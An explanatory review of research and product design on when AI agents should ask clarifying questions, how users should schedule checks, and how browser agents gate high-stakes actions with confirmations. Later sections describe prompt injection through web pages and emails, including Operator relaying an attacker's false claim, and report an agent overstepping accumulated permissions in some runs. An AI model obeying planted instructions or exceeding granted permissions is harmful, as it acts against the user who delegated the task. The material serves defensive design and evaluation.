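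The scores also somewhat overstate how well a model would do in real work, because they count the best of three attempts and a user normally gets one. If the three attempts at a task succeed or fail independently, a model could score 80% while succeeding in as few as 41% of single attempts. In practice, an agent tends to repeat its successes and failures on the same task, so its single-attempt success rate is probably between 41% and 80%.

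Two-thirds of the tasks are public, and some newer models may have been trained on them or on similar ones. Such training can raise scores substantially. In an experiment by Scale AI, training a model with a reward for good questions raised its Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks. These gains may be real, but a model that has learned to expect several gaps in every task might do less well on a task with none.

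### Search agents that keep searching

Agents that research questions on the web can also fail by searching too much. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 ambiguities. Each question requires a chain of searches, where the answer found in one search determines what the agent looks for next.

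One question involves a city above 40 degrees north that ranks in the top three for beer festivals. The original version also gave its nickname, "Ice City", but the researchers removed it. The description now fits Munich if the ranking covers the world, and Harbin if it covers only China. An agent that picks the wrong city can work through the rest of the question without running into an error. Other questions contain mistakes. In one, the researchers replaced "Land of Windmills", meaning the Netherlands, with an invented nickname that fits no country.

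At each step, the agent can search, ask or answer. If it asks a good question, a simulated user gives it a clue, such as the date of a football match. Asking a question at an unambiguous step counts against the agent.

When given no hint that the questions might be ambiguous, the best model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, got 43% of the final answers right. It got 71% right when the researchers restored the missing details. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 41% to 81%.

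Tao and colleagues compared how nine models behaved at the same 146 ambiguous steps. When models searched and then asked, they got past the step 93.4% of the time on average. When they guessed instead, they succeeded 56.5% of the time after three or fewer searches and 51.9% after more than three. Yet the model that searched and then asked most often did so at only 55% of the steps, and most models did so at less than a third.

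Tao and colleagues think that agents that keep searching have often noticed several candidates but fail to ask about them. This is plausible, and eight of the nine models did worse after many searches than after few. But nobody assigned the models to search more or less. Difficult steps may make agents both search longer and fail more often, so the extra searching may not itself be harmful. The evidence that asking helps a lot is more convincing, particularly since the user had exactly the clue the agent needed.

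Because DiscoBench includes unambiguous steps, it also shows why a simple count of correct decisions can mislead. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, yet it chose correctly between asking and continuing at 52% of the steps, mostly because it didn't ask when no question was needed. Its F1 score for detecting ambiguity was 16%. When it did ask, it asked the right question 95% of the time, so its weakness was in recognizing when to ask.

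A reminder to watch for ambiguity raised the models' average F1 score from 45% to 65%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 29% to 34%. When a question contains two or three ambiguities, finding one isn't enough to answer it correctly. The models tested date from the first half of 2026 and include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Newer models from the same developers have since scored higher on HiL-Bench.

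### What a question score leaves out

Ask-F1 gives every gap the same weight. An agent that asks five good questions about five gaps scores 100%. If it adds one needless question, its score falls to 91%. If it skips one of the five and guesses, its score falls to 89%. For someone booking a hotel, though, a needless question about the floor wastes $2 worth of time, while a guess about the town can waste $200.

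HiL-Bench reduces this problem by including only gaps that could spoil the result. But it treats an error that someone can correct in a minute the same as one that destroys a year of records. Ask-F1 also doesn't cover confirmation requests, so it wouldn't penalize an agent that asked about every gap in its instructions and then deleted the wrong database without checking first.

Testers who consider missed gaps worse than needless questions can give recall more weight. Under F2, a common variant that does this, the needless question in the example above would lower the score to 96% and the missed gap to 83%. But F2 still treats all gaps alike. Tang and colleagues come closer to measuring what matters by calculating how much worse a plan could turn out without each missing fact. Their method works only when software can score every plan, which is rarely possible for an email or a holiday.

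A second objection is that every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so an agent is never rewarded for asking nothing. Useless questions lower its precision, but it can safely assume that some question is needed. Ask-F1 also can't score an agent that asks nothing on a task with no gaps, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

This objection applies only partly to DiscoBench, because its agents have to recognise individual steps at which they shouldn't ask. But every question in the main test has at least one ambiguity, so a developer who wants to measure over-asking would also need a test with whole tasks that an agent should complete without asking, such as LHAW with its benign variants.

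The third objection concerns the language model that decides which questions are relevant. HiL-Bench compared its decisions with people's. The model accepted 91% of the questions that people considered relevant, and people agreed with 97% of its acceptances. For tasks on which the model rejected too many good questions, the researchers added more examples of acceptable wording until it accepted more than 85% of them.

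The remaining errors make the published Ask-F1 scores slightly too low. At 91%, an agent that asks one good question about each of four gaps has a 69% chance of getting all four answers the first time. It can rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection still lowers its precision. These errors don't explain why agents missed more than half of the gaps.

A larger difference is that people don't answer like this. After Tang and colleagues' agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. People can also be more helpful than the HiL-Bench model, which rejects any broad question. A colleague asked "Is there anything else I should know?" might well mention a deadline missing from the records. HiL-Bench has good reason to reject that question, since an agent could otherwise collect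 every answer at once, but this means an agent gets no credit for helping a forgetful user remember.

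## When in a task to ask

An agent can ask the right question at the wrong moment. Ask-F1 gives a question full credit whether the agent asks it before its first tool call or just before it submits its work. In LHAW, by contrast, Pu and colleagues had a language model flag agents that asked only after they needed the information, or that asked three or more questions at the very start without exploring first.

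Timing also matters when the agent has all the information it needs. A user supervising a long run has to decide how often to check the work, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

### How an answer loses value

Suppose the agent in the Springfield case guesses Illinois and looks up trains, restaurants and a taxi before it books the room. If the user then says the conference is in Missouri, the agent has to discard all of it. Gulati and colleagues express this loss as an upper limit on what a late answer can be worth:

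value of the answer now ≤ value of the answer at the start × (1 − C)

C, or commitment, is best read as the share of the task's work that the agent has already done and that depends on the missing fact. Suppose knowing the town at the start would be worth $20. If the agent has done 60% of the work, all of it for a particular town, C is 60% and the answer is now worth at most $8. If only a third of that completed work depends on the town, C is 20% and the answer can still be worth up to $16.

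Gulati and colleagues expected C to grow at different rates for the four kinds of information in LHAW. A goal shapes nearly every step, so an agent that misunderstands it goes wrong from the beginning. They expected much the same of context. An input, such as a file's location, affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by exploring. An agent may not notice a constraint until after breaking it, and the repair can then take more effort than the information is worth.

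The limit assumes that an agent can't undo what it has done, which is true of a sent email but not of most code. It also counts all actions equally, whatever their consequences. Paying for a non-refundable room may be one action out of 30, so it raises C by only about three percentage points, but learning the right town afterward is worth almost nothing. In that case the agent needs to ask before it pays, whatever percentage of the run has gone by.

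### Supplying the missing fact at different points

Gulati and colleagues measured the decline by giving agents the missing fact at a chosen point in the task, in a message worded like a user's afterthought: "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment separated the value of timing from an agent's skill at noticing that information was missing.

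The researchers used 84 tasks from LHAW: 36 that require a variety of tools, 30 office tasks and 18 software repairs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the tool tasks. For each model and task, the researchers first measured how many actions the model took with complete instructions. They then supplied the missing fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number of actions. In two other conditions, the model had the fact from the start or never got it. Each model attempted each task three times per condition, for a total of 6,048 runs.

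The results below show how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded. A case is one model working on one task.

| Missing information | Cases | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 18 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool tasks | 28 | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, software repairs | 21 | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
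| Input, software repairs | 24 | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, software repairs | 31 | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On the tool tasks, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second action. When the agent learned the goal at 30%, the success rate fell to 50%, and at 70%, learning it no longer helped.

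One task called for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis". Without clarification, the models produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs, when the user wanted CSV. An agent that learned this 10% of the way through the task produced CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

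Gulati and colleagues conclude that questions about inputs can wait longer, until about halfway through the task. Their tool-task results hardly support this. Agents succeeded 36% of the time with an input answer at the 50% mark and 33% of the time with no answer, a difference of about one case in 28. Relative to their starting value, input answers lost value at least as fast as goal answers. At the 30% mark, a goal answer kept about a quarter of its starting value and an input answer about an eighth. The researchers' own significance tests found no point at which supplying an input reliably helped.

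Even the steep fall for goals, from 78% to 50%, is a change from 14 successes to 9 in 18 cases. Some of those cases are different models attempting the same task, so the 18 are not independent evidence.

Success declines much more slowly in the software repairs. An agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for one that never learned it. This is probably because the agent could still edit the code before submitting it. The decline also looks gentler than it is because a few repairs took only one action on average, so all five timings fell at the same point.

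These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that delaying any kind of clarification past the midpoint makes performance worse than never asking. On software repairs, agents that learned a constraint 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. Late answers about goals and inputs also helped. The main support for the claim comes from the tool tasks, where agents that received input information 90% of the way through succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for those that never received it, a difference of about two cases.

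The office tasks add little evidence about when to ask, because the models' best success rate was only 29% even with complete instructions. One of them does show how a late answer could do harm. The instructions for a budget report omitted the requirement that all figures be in thousands. When agents learned this halfway through, they tried to rescale finished tables and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

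Delay wastes work even when the agent recovers. On the office tasks, the share of early actions that didn't appear in a run with complete instructions rose from zero to 22% as the answer came later. On software repairs, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. Some of these actions may have been useful exploration, so the figures are upper limits on the waste.

Gulati and colleagues found that different models succeeded and failed on similar tasks, and they take this as evidence that the effects of timing come from the tasks, not the models. But the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so the results would be similar even if timing made no difference.

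### When agents chose to ask

In another 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three of the models decide when to ask, though the instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a single question in 23% of its sessions, on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash didn't ask any.

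Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. They took the best time to ask about a missing goal from the tool tasks, but recorded the models' questions on office tasks, where supplying the goal made no reliable difference at any point. They also say GPT-5.2 asked too much, although every task had something missing. Some of the gaps were benign, so some of its questions may have been needless, but its 52% rate of asking doesn't show that.

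Still, a first question 43% or 50% of the way through a task is hard to defend if it concerns the task's purpose. By then the agent has done about half the work on a guess it could have checked at the start.

### Asking before the work begins

A simple remedy is to make the agent ask all its questions before it starts work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks based on real commissions from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, each worth at least $4,000 to the freelancer. Every task begins with an incomplete request for new software. A language model plays the client, and another checks its replies before the agent sees them.

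In one version, the agent could inspect the files and ask any number of questions, but it had to stop asking before it wrote any code. In the other, it could alternate between asking and coding.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, all questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Tasks passed, questions allowed during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Score on the client's requirements, all questions before coding | 72% | 73% |
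| Score on the client's requirements, questions allowed during coding | 59% | 51% |

Allowing agents to ask questions during coding roughly halved GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate and cut GLM-5.3 Flash's by two-thirds, even though the agents could still ask everything at the start. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents mixed up their old assumptions with the client's later answers. An agent that expects further chances to ask may also settle for fewer answers before it builds. The lower scores on the client's requirements fit either explanation.

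The result favours early questions partly because the simulated client knows all the requirements from the start and never changes them. Real clients seem to settle many of theirs early. In the Upwork conversations behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the conversation's duration. The rest came later, and some clients may not have known what they wanted until they saw a draft.

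Agents can also stop asking too soon. Nine current models began coding after getting complete answers on only 34–54% of the hidden requirements, on average. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 75% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at the start, but 49% when it had to ask for the hidden ones. An agent told to ask first still has to make the harder judgment of when it has asked enough.

### Asking while other work continues

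Asking early also saves time if the agent can keep working while it waits. Suppose the user takes 30 minutes to reply, and the agent has 20 minutes of work that doesn't depend on the town, such as filling in a travel approval form. If the agent asks about Springfield before filling in the form, it has both the answer and the completed form after 30 minutes, rather than the 50 it would take if it asked afterward.

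*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses this choice with a mathematical model in which an agent can search for a missing fact, ask for it or do other work. In the model, having other work to do can make it better to ask sooner. This advantage disappears in a system like Anthropic's, where the agent stops until the user responds.

The same analysis shows when an agent should give up searching. Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, and a the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

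p × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − a)^k)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user's inbox contains the venue's address, and each search would find it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, after two to 14% and after three to 8%, because each failure makes it more likely that the address isn't there. At some point another search is no longer worth the time. The agent can also ask the user for the address and keep searching, then withdraw the question if it finds the address before the user replies.

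Many people now run several agents at once, and answering one agent's question delays the others. A question about a coupon may hold up one about a payment deadline. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that considers each task separately is always optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on all the others in the queue. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other cut total costs by 18–31% on average, compared with three standard rules. The method assumes that every answer is correct and that the system knows the odds of finding each fact, and neither assumption is safe with real users and inboxes.

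### How people check a long run

An agent with complete instructions can still make mistakes, so someone has to check its work. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking a trip, filling a shopping cart and editing an image. Most of the agents they had reviewed worked from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result.

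The participants usually went through four stages:

1. **Confirm:** compare the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose:** if something is wrong, go back through the record step by step until they find the first error.
3. **Correct:** tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

A typical error was a mismatch between the agent's log and its actions. In one hotel booking, the log recorded the agent clicking July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. A user who discovers this only at the end has to search the whole run for the mistake and then wait for the agent to choose a hotel again.

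Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant would rather have done the task without the agent.

These checks are unusual confirmation requests because they cover steps the agent has already taken, so a user who says no is asking for a repair rather than preventing an action.

### The expected time for a schedule of checks

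Zhou and colleagues looked for the schedule of checks that takes the least time on average. Horvitz had worked out when a program should act or ask about a single action, but in a schedule each check affects the value of the next.

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let V(i) be the expected time from step i onwards under the best possible schedule. The expected time with the next check at j is then

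T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

where Σ means adding up the results for every step m from i + 1 to j. The terms work as follows:

- **Confirm** is the time the user takes to look at the work after step j. It applies whether or not there is an error.
- **P(no error) × V(j)** covers the case in which all the new steps are right. The user has now confirmed step j, and only the time after it remains. The probability is the product of the success probabilities of the new steps.
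- **P(first error at m)** is the probability that the steps before m are right and step m is wrong.
- **Diagnose** is the time the user takes to inspect each new step up to and including m.
- **Correct** is the time needed to explain the mistake. Zhou and colleagues leave it out when they compare schedules, because users have to correct errors under any schedule.
- **Redo** is the time the agent takes to repeat steps m to j.
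- **V(m − 1)** is the time still to come. The user has confirmed the steps before m, but the agent may get step m wrong again, so the repeated steps need another check.

V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible positions for the next check. Each value depends on values for later steps, so the calculation starts at the end of the task, where there is always a final check, and works backwards.

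### Five steps, two checks

In Zhou and colleagues' example, an agent has five steps to complete, with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. The product of these, about 32%, is its chance of finishing without an error. Confirming the work, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

Suppose the user has already confirmed four steps. The only remaining check comes after step 5. It takes one unit, and there is a 15% chance that the user then has to inspect the step, wait for the agent to redo it and check again:

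V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4))

Solving this gives V(4) = 1.3 / 0.85, or about 1.5 units.

With three steps confirmed, the user can check after step 4 and again after step 5, which takes 3.1 units on average, or wait until the end, which takes 2.4. Waiting is better because both steps are fairly reliable. Continuing backwards in the same way produces the full schedule:

| Steps confirmed so far | Best time for the next check | Expected time remaining |
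|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.5 units |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 units |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 units |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 units |
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 units |

If the agent makes no mistakes, the user checks twice, after steps 2 and 5. The user checks after step 3 only if they find that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong.

The first check comes after step 2 because the agent makes more errors in the first two steps. It gets both of them right only 49% of the time, while it gets all of the last three right 65% of the time. This schedule takes 7.5 units of time on average, compared with 9.7 for checking only at the end and 9.0 for checking after every step. The exact position of the first check matters less. Moving it to step 1 raises the average to 7.8 units, and moving it to step 3 raises it to 8.0.

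The best schedule for checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues calculate that a user should check almost every step if the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, one check at the end is enough. About one run in seven would still contain an error, but finding and fixing it would take less time than checking repeatedly.

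Reliability can also vary within a task. When Zhou and colleagues set the success rate at 75% for four steps in the middle of a run and at 90% or more for the others, the best schedule had more checks in that stretch. A product could therefore check more often on websites where its agent has often failed and less often on those it handles well.

### Testing the schedule with people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played Overcooked, a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the simulation controlled where each error occurred.

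With intermediate checks, people took an average of 229 seconds per task, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. They spent more time confirming, but less time looking for errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each check was also quicker, because it covered fewer steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a check at the end, and two had no preference.

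Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, made little difference when it came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit for an ordinary run. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the 13.5% figure comes from comparing pairs of trials in which something went wrong. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks would only add time to them. That share will grow as agents become more reliable.

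The experiment compared this schedule only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that people need this particular schedule. Evenly spaced checks might have done as well. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, their schedule was only slightly better than the best policy of randomly placed checks, which used about the same number. Getting the number of checks roughly right seems to matter more than choosing the exact steps.

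Participants also had nothing to do but wait for the agent. A user in a meeting might take an hour to notice an intermediate check, and an agent that stopped to wait for a reply would lose far more time than the 36 seconds the check was expected to save.

The calculation also assumes that users notice every error they check for, but in the earlier observations, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials. In two of those five, the agent's hotel booking was arguably worse than the alternatives but not clearly wrong. If users miss errors, each check is worth less than the formula implies.

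### When each review takes longer than the last

In Zhou and colleagues' calculation, a user reviews only the work done since the last check. But someone supervising a long report may have to reread the whole draft each time, so later reviews take longer. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) study this case for a user who can do only a fixed number of reviews.

The following results assume that the agent drifts further from what the user wants the longer it works alone. If reviews took no time, the best schedule would space them almost evenly. If longer drafts take longer to review, the gaps between reviews should stay the same or grow as the work goes on, because a longer first gap also delays every later review. With three reviews, adding one section before the first makes the user read an extra section three times, while adding it just before the last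 makes them read it once.

Luo and Ding tested several schedules on agents that wrote a literature review or built a web page in ten sections. Language models played the users, and others scored the results from 1 to 10:

| Reviews after sections | Total sections reviewed | Web page score | Literature review score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.36 | 3.93 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6.21 | 4.86 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 10 | 7.74 | 4.94 |
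| 1, 4 and 9 | 14 | 7.04 | 5.06 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 15 | 7.56 | 5.01 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 24 | 6.58 | 5.05 |

Reviewing the work clearly helped, but the evidence on when to review it is weaker. For literature reviews, the five schedules with reviews scored almost the same, so early reviews mainly reduced the amount of reading. For web pages, late reviews did worse, but the test had only ten pages, and the difference between the best schedule and the evenly spaced one was smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Another schedule with growing gaps between reviews, at sections 1, 4 and 9, scored below the evenly spaced one.

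The rule also assumes the agent is equally likely to drift at every stage. If the hardest part of a report is its final analysis, the user may need to save a review for it.

### Steps that nobody can redo

All of these schedules assume that the agent can fix a mistake once someone finds it. Suppose the five steps in Zhou and colleagues' example are choosing the town, the dates, the hotel and the rate, and then paying. The best schedule has the user check after steps 2 and 5. By the second check the agent has already paid, and it may not be able to correct a wrong hotel or rate.

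The schedule fails here because Zhou and colleagues count only time. Even after the user has confirmed the town and dates, the agent has a 23.5% chance of choosing the wrong hotel or rate. If a mistaken booking costs $200, the expected loss from letting the agent pay without checking first is $47. If a unit of time is one minute and the user earns $60 an hour, a check before the payment costs about $1.

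Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They suggest counting money and risk when measuring how bad an error is, and requiring a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems. The second suggestion matters more as agents improve, because at 99% reliability per step, their formula puts the only check at the end of a 16-step run, even if step 15 deletes a database.

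## Confirmation in browser and computer-use agents

An agent can ask for confirmation before every high-stakes action only if the agent or the software around it recognises the action first. This is easy when the agent works through purpose-built tools. If a developer gives it a tool named "delete_email", ordinary software can block every call to that tool until the user approves. Browser and computer-use agents operate websites and programs through the same screens that people use, so a click that pays for a hotel room looks the same as any other click to the software around the agent.

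### A click has no label

In a guide for developers, OpenAI shows a model searching a web page by sending a left click 405 pixels across and 157 pixels down, followed by the text "penguin". The coordinates don't show whether the target is a search box or a "Pay now" button, so someone or something has to work out from the screenshot what the click will do.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends letting the model write short programs instead of sending individual clicks. One program can combine several actions with loops and conditions. If the agent asks for confirmation only before each program runs, one approval may cover clicks on pages that haven't loaded yet.

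Some agents read a description of the page's buttons and fields, either with a picture of the page or instead of one. These descriptions are often poor. Gao (2026), in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, tested agents on 60 kinds of web component, such as menus and date pickers. A mid-tier model completed 91% of the tasks when the components used plain HTML, and between 68% and 87% with eight popular component libraries. Many failures involved controls whose function or current state was hard to recover from the page's code. Gao did not test whether agents recognised danger, but an agent that misreads a button is also likely to misjudge whether pressing it needs approval.

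The agent also works inside accounts that the user has already signed in to. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, part of its Codex documentation, warns that websites may treat the agent's approved clicks and form submissions as the user's own. A hotel, for example, has no reason to question a booking from a regular customer's account. Signing in also tends to give the agent far more access than it needs. A user who lets it into an email account to find one address has usually made it able to delete every message as well.

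Attackers can exploit this access through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's rule for developers is that text on the screen can't grant permission or override the user. An agent that reads "The account holder has approved this transfer" on a page should treat the sentence as something a stranger wrote.

### What triggers a prompt

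The simplest approach is to train the model to recognise when to ask. OpenAI did this with Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily that harm could be reversed. It then trained the model to ask before completing actions that affect the world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. An unofficial copy of the agent's instructions, *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, requires confirmation before the final step but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, it trained that model on further examples of when to confirm and when to refuse.

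Microsoft took a similar approach with Fara-7B, a small computer-use model it released in November 2025. Microsoft trained it to stop at "critical points", where it needs the user's personal data or consent before doing something irreversible.

A developer can also write a fixed list of actions that require confirmation. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, for Anthropic's browser agent, lists four kinds of action that need explicit permission in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering potentially sensitive information and deleting things permanently. It also lists actions that Claude may not take at all, including making purchases, creating accounts and handling card details.

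Anthropic has moved actions between these lists. During the pilot, Claude could make purchases if users confirmed them, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, but now it may not make them at all. Anthropic prohibited permanent deletions in an earlier version of the guide but now allows them with permission.

Even with a fixed list of actions that require confirmation, the agent or another system must still judge whether a particular click in a browser will delete a file. Rules about websites are easier to enforce, because ordinary software can read the address of every page and block an agent from a banking site without interpreting a screenshot.

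The third option is a separate check on each action. In Claude in Chrome's "Automatically approve" mode, the default in its newer side panel, Claude reviews each action for safety before taking it. If the review blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step. OpenAI's Auto-review uses a second model to check certain commands in Codex and block unsafe ones.

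Google added a similar check to Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model it released to developers in October 2025. A safety service outside the model examines each proposed action and can mark it as requiring confirmation. The developer's software must then ask the user. In December 2025, Google described a second model for its Chrome agent, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each action serves the user's goal. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so a malicious page has little opportunity to influence it.

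Anthropic's check can see the latest screenshot, according to the company's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*. The screenshot can show that a button labelled "Continue" will charge a card, which a brief description might leave out. But it also exposes the check to any text an attacker has put on the page.

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an open-source research system from 2025, uses both fixed labels and a language model's judgment to decide when to ask for confirmation. Its developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. The system asks the user before taking an always irreversible action and takes a never irreversible one without asking. For possibly irreversible actions, a language model decides whether to ask. Clicking is in this last group because a click can have almost any effect.

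### What one approval covers

Approval for a single action is the easiest kind to understand, but an agent may take dozens of actions to book a room. Anthropic therefore lets users approve one action or every action on a website. Even after a user approves a whole site, Claude asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation.

In Codex, the user approves one app at a time and can choose "Always allow" for future tasks. This works better for a calculator than for a browser, because always allowing Chrome also covers the user's email, bank and shopping accounts. OpenAI says Codex may still ask before sensitive or disruptive actions, but once the browser is approved, that protection depends on the model's judgment about when to ask.

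Users can also approve a plan. In the older version of Claude's side panel, the user sees which websites Claude intends to visit and how it will approach the task, and can approve the plan or ask for changes. Once the user approves the plan, Claude must ask before departing from it. Magentic-UI also lets the user edit the steps directly before the agent starts. Reviewing a plan can help the user catch an error early, such as the wrong town in OpenAI's London example, but the plan can't show a price that the agent hasn't found yet.

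Approvals also have to expire, and agents that run continuously make this harder. In September 2026, OpenAI launched such agents, called "dots", which each have their own cloud computer and take on a series of tasks over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which someone revoked a permission or changed the scope of the task partway through. The agent responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change of permission was explicit.

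The agent did less well when it wasn't told that its permissions had changed. In another test, it carried out a series of related tasks and had to infer from records and context what each allowed. With five tasks between the first and last, OpenAI flagged 8.6% of the runs, mostly for moderate oversteps such as carrying information from one task into another. With ten, it flagged 19.7%. No run led to a severe breach, but the results suggest that an agent becomes less reliable at judging what it may do as permissions accumulate.

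### What the user sees

In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator has selected all the emails under a Gmail label and asks, "I'm about to delete them. Should I proceed?" The request includes the label and the action, but it would be more useful if it also included the number of emails and how long the user could recover them after deletion.

The wording of a confirmation request can also mislead the user. OpenAI tested Operator with an email that appeared to come from the user and contained a link to a survey. Operator told the user about a survey "that you requested me to complete" and asked whether to open the link. OpenAI counts this as a success because the agent paused. But the agent had repeated the attacker's false claim as fact, so a busy user might have said yes. A better warning would have been "An email claims to be from you and asks me to open this link."

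An agent also shouldn't be able to approve its own requests for permission. If it could click anything on the screen, it could click "Allow" on them. OpenAI prevents Codex from operating the Codex app, controlling terminal apps, or approving security prompts on the user's computer.

### Watching and taking over

For some steps, developers want the user to do more than confirm. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a takeover mode in which the user types passwords and payment details into the browser. Operator doesn't collect or screenshot what the user enters. This protects the information as well as the purchase, whereas asking for confirmation and then having the agent type the password would protect only the purchase.

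On sensitive sites such as email, Operator also had a "watch mode", which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI kept this mode in ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, which combined Operator's browser with other tools. Watch mode lets the user stop mistakes that don't trigger a confirmation prompt, but it removes much of the benefit of delegating because the user can't do anything else while the agent works. Software can also detect that a page is open more easily than it can detect that someone is reading it.

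For Codex, OpenAI relies more on advice to users. It tells them to stay present for payments and for changes to account, security or privacy settings, and to keep sensitive apps closed unless the task requires them.

The systems combine these choices in different ways:

| System | What triggers a prompt | What an approval covers | Watching or taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (2025) | The model's training, plus a monitor for prompt injection | The final step | User enters passwords and card details, and watches on sensitive sites |
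| Codex computer use (2026) | Use of a new app, or the model's judgment | One app, for now or always | OpenAI advises users to stay present for payments |
| Claude in Chrome (2026) | The chosen mode, a fixed list and a safety check | One action, one website or a plan | User completes purchases |
| Google's agent in Chrome (as of December 2025) | Listed sites and actions, plus a second model | A sensitive site, a sign-in or an action | User may have to complete the last step |
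| Magentic-UI (2025) | Labels on actions, plus a model for unclear cases | A plan, then individual actions | User can take over the browser at any time |
| Fara-7B (2025) | The model's training | One critical point | Depends on the software running the model |

### Booking a room with three agents

Suppose a user asks for a refundable room in Springfield, Illinois, on a hotel website where they have an account but no stored card.

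When booking a hotel, Operator could search, enter the dates and choose a room without asking. When the site requested a password, the user took over the browser to sign in, then handed it back. The user took over again to enter the card details. Operator was then supposed to ask before it submitted the booking. Of these three interruptions, only the last was a confirmation request, and it was the main protection against a wrong date or rate.

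In Claude in Chrome's newer side panel, with manual approval, Claude might start by asking a question or two about what the user wants. It then asks before acting on the hotel's site. If the user chooses "Allow all for this website", Claude can search and select dates without further prompts. It has to ask again before typing potentially sensitive information, which might include the guest's home address. It has to stop at the payment page because it isn't allowed to handle card data or make purchases. The user enters the card details and clicks the final button.

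That last click serves as a confirmation, and is arguably better than approving the agent's summary, because the user sees the hotel's own page with the real dates and price. But the booking can't go through while the user is on a flight.

Automatic approval would remove most of the earlier prompts but not the ban on purchases. Anthropic also offers a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which Claude "doesn't pause to ask". This mode seems to conflict with Anthropic's list of actions that need explicit permission in every mode, unless the user can give that permission in the original request.

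Google's December 2025 design falls between the two. Chrome asks before using a saved password to sign in, and the model has no access to the password. Before a purchase, the agent tries to get the user's permission or asks the user to complete it themselves.

### What the published tests measured

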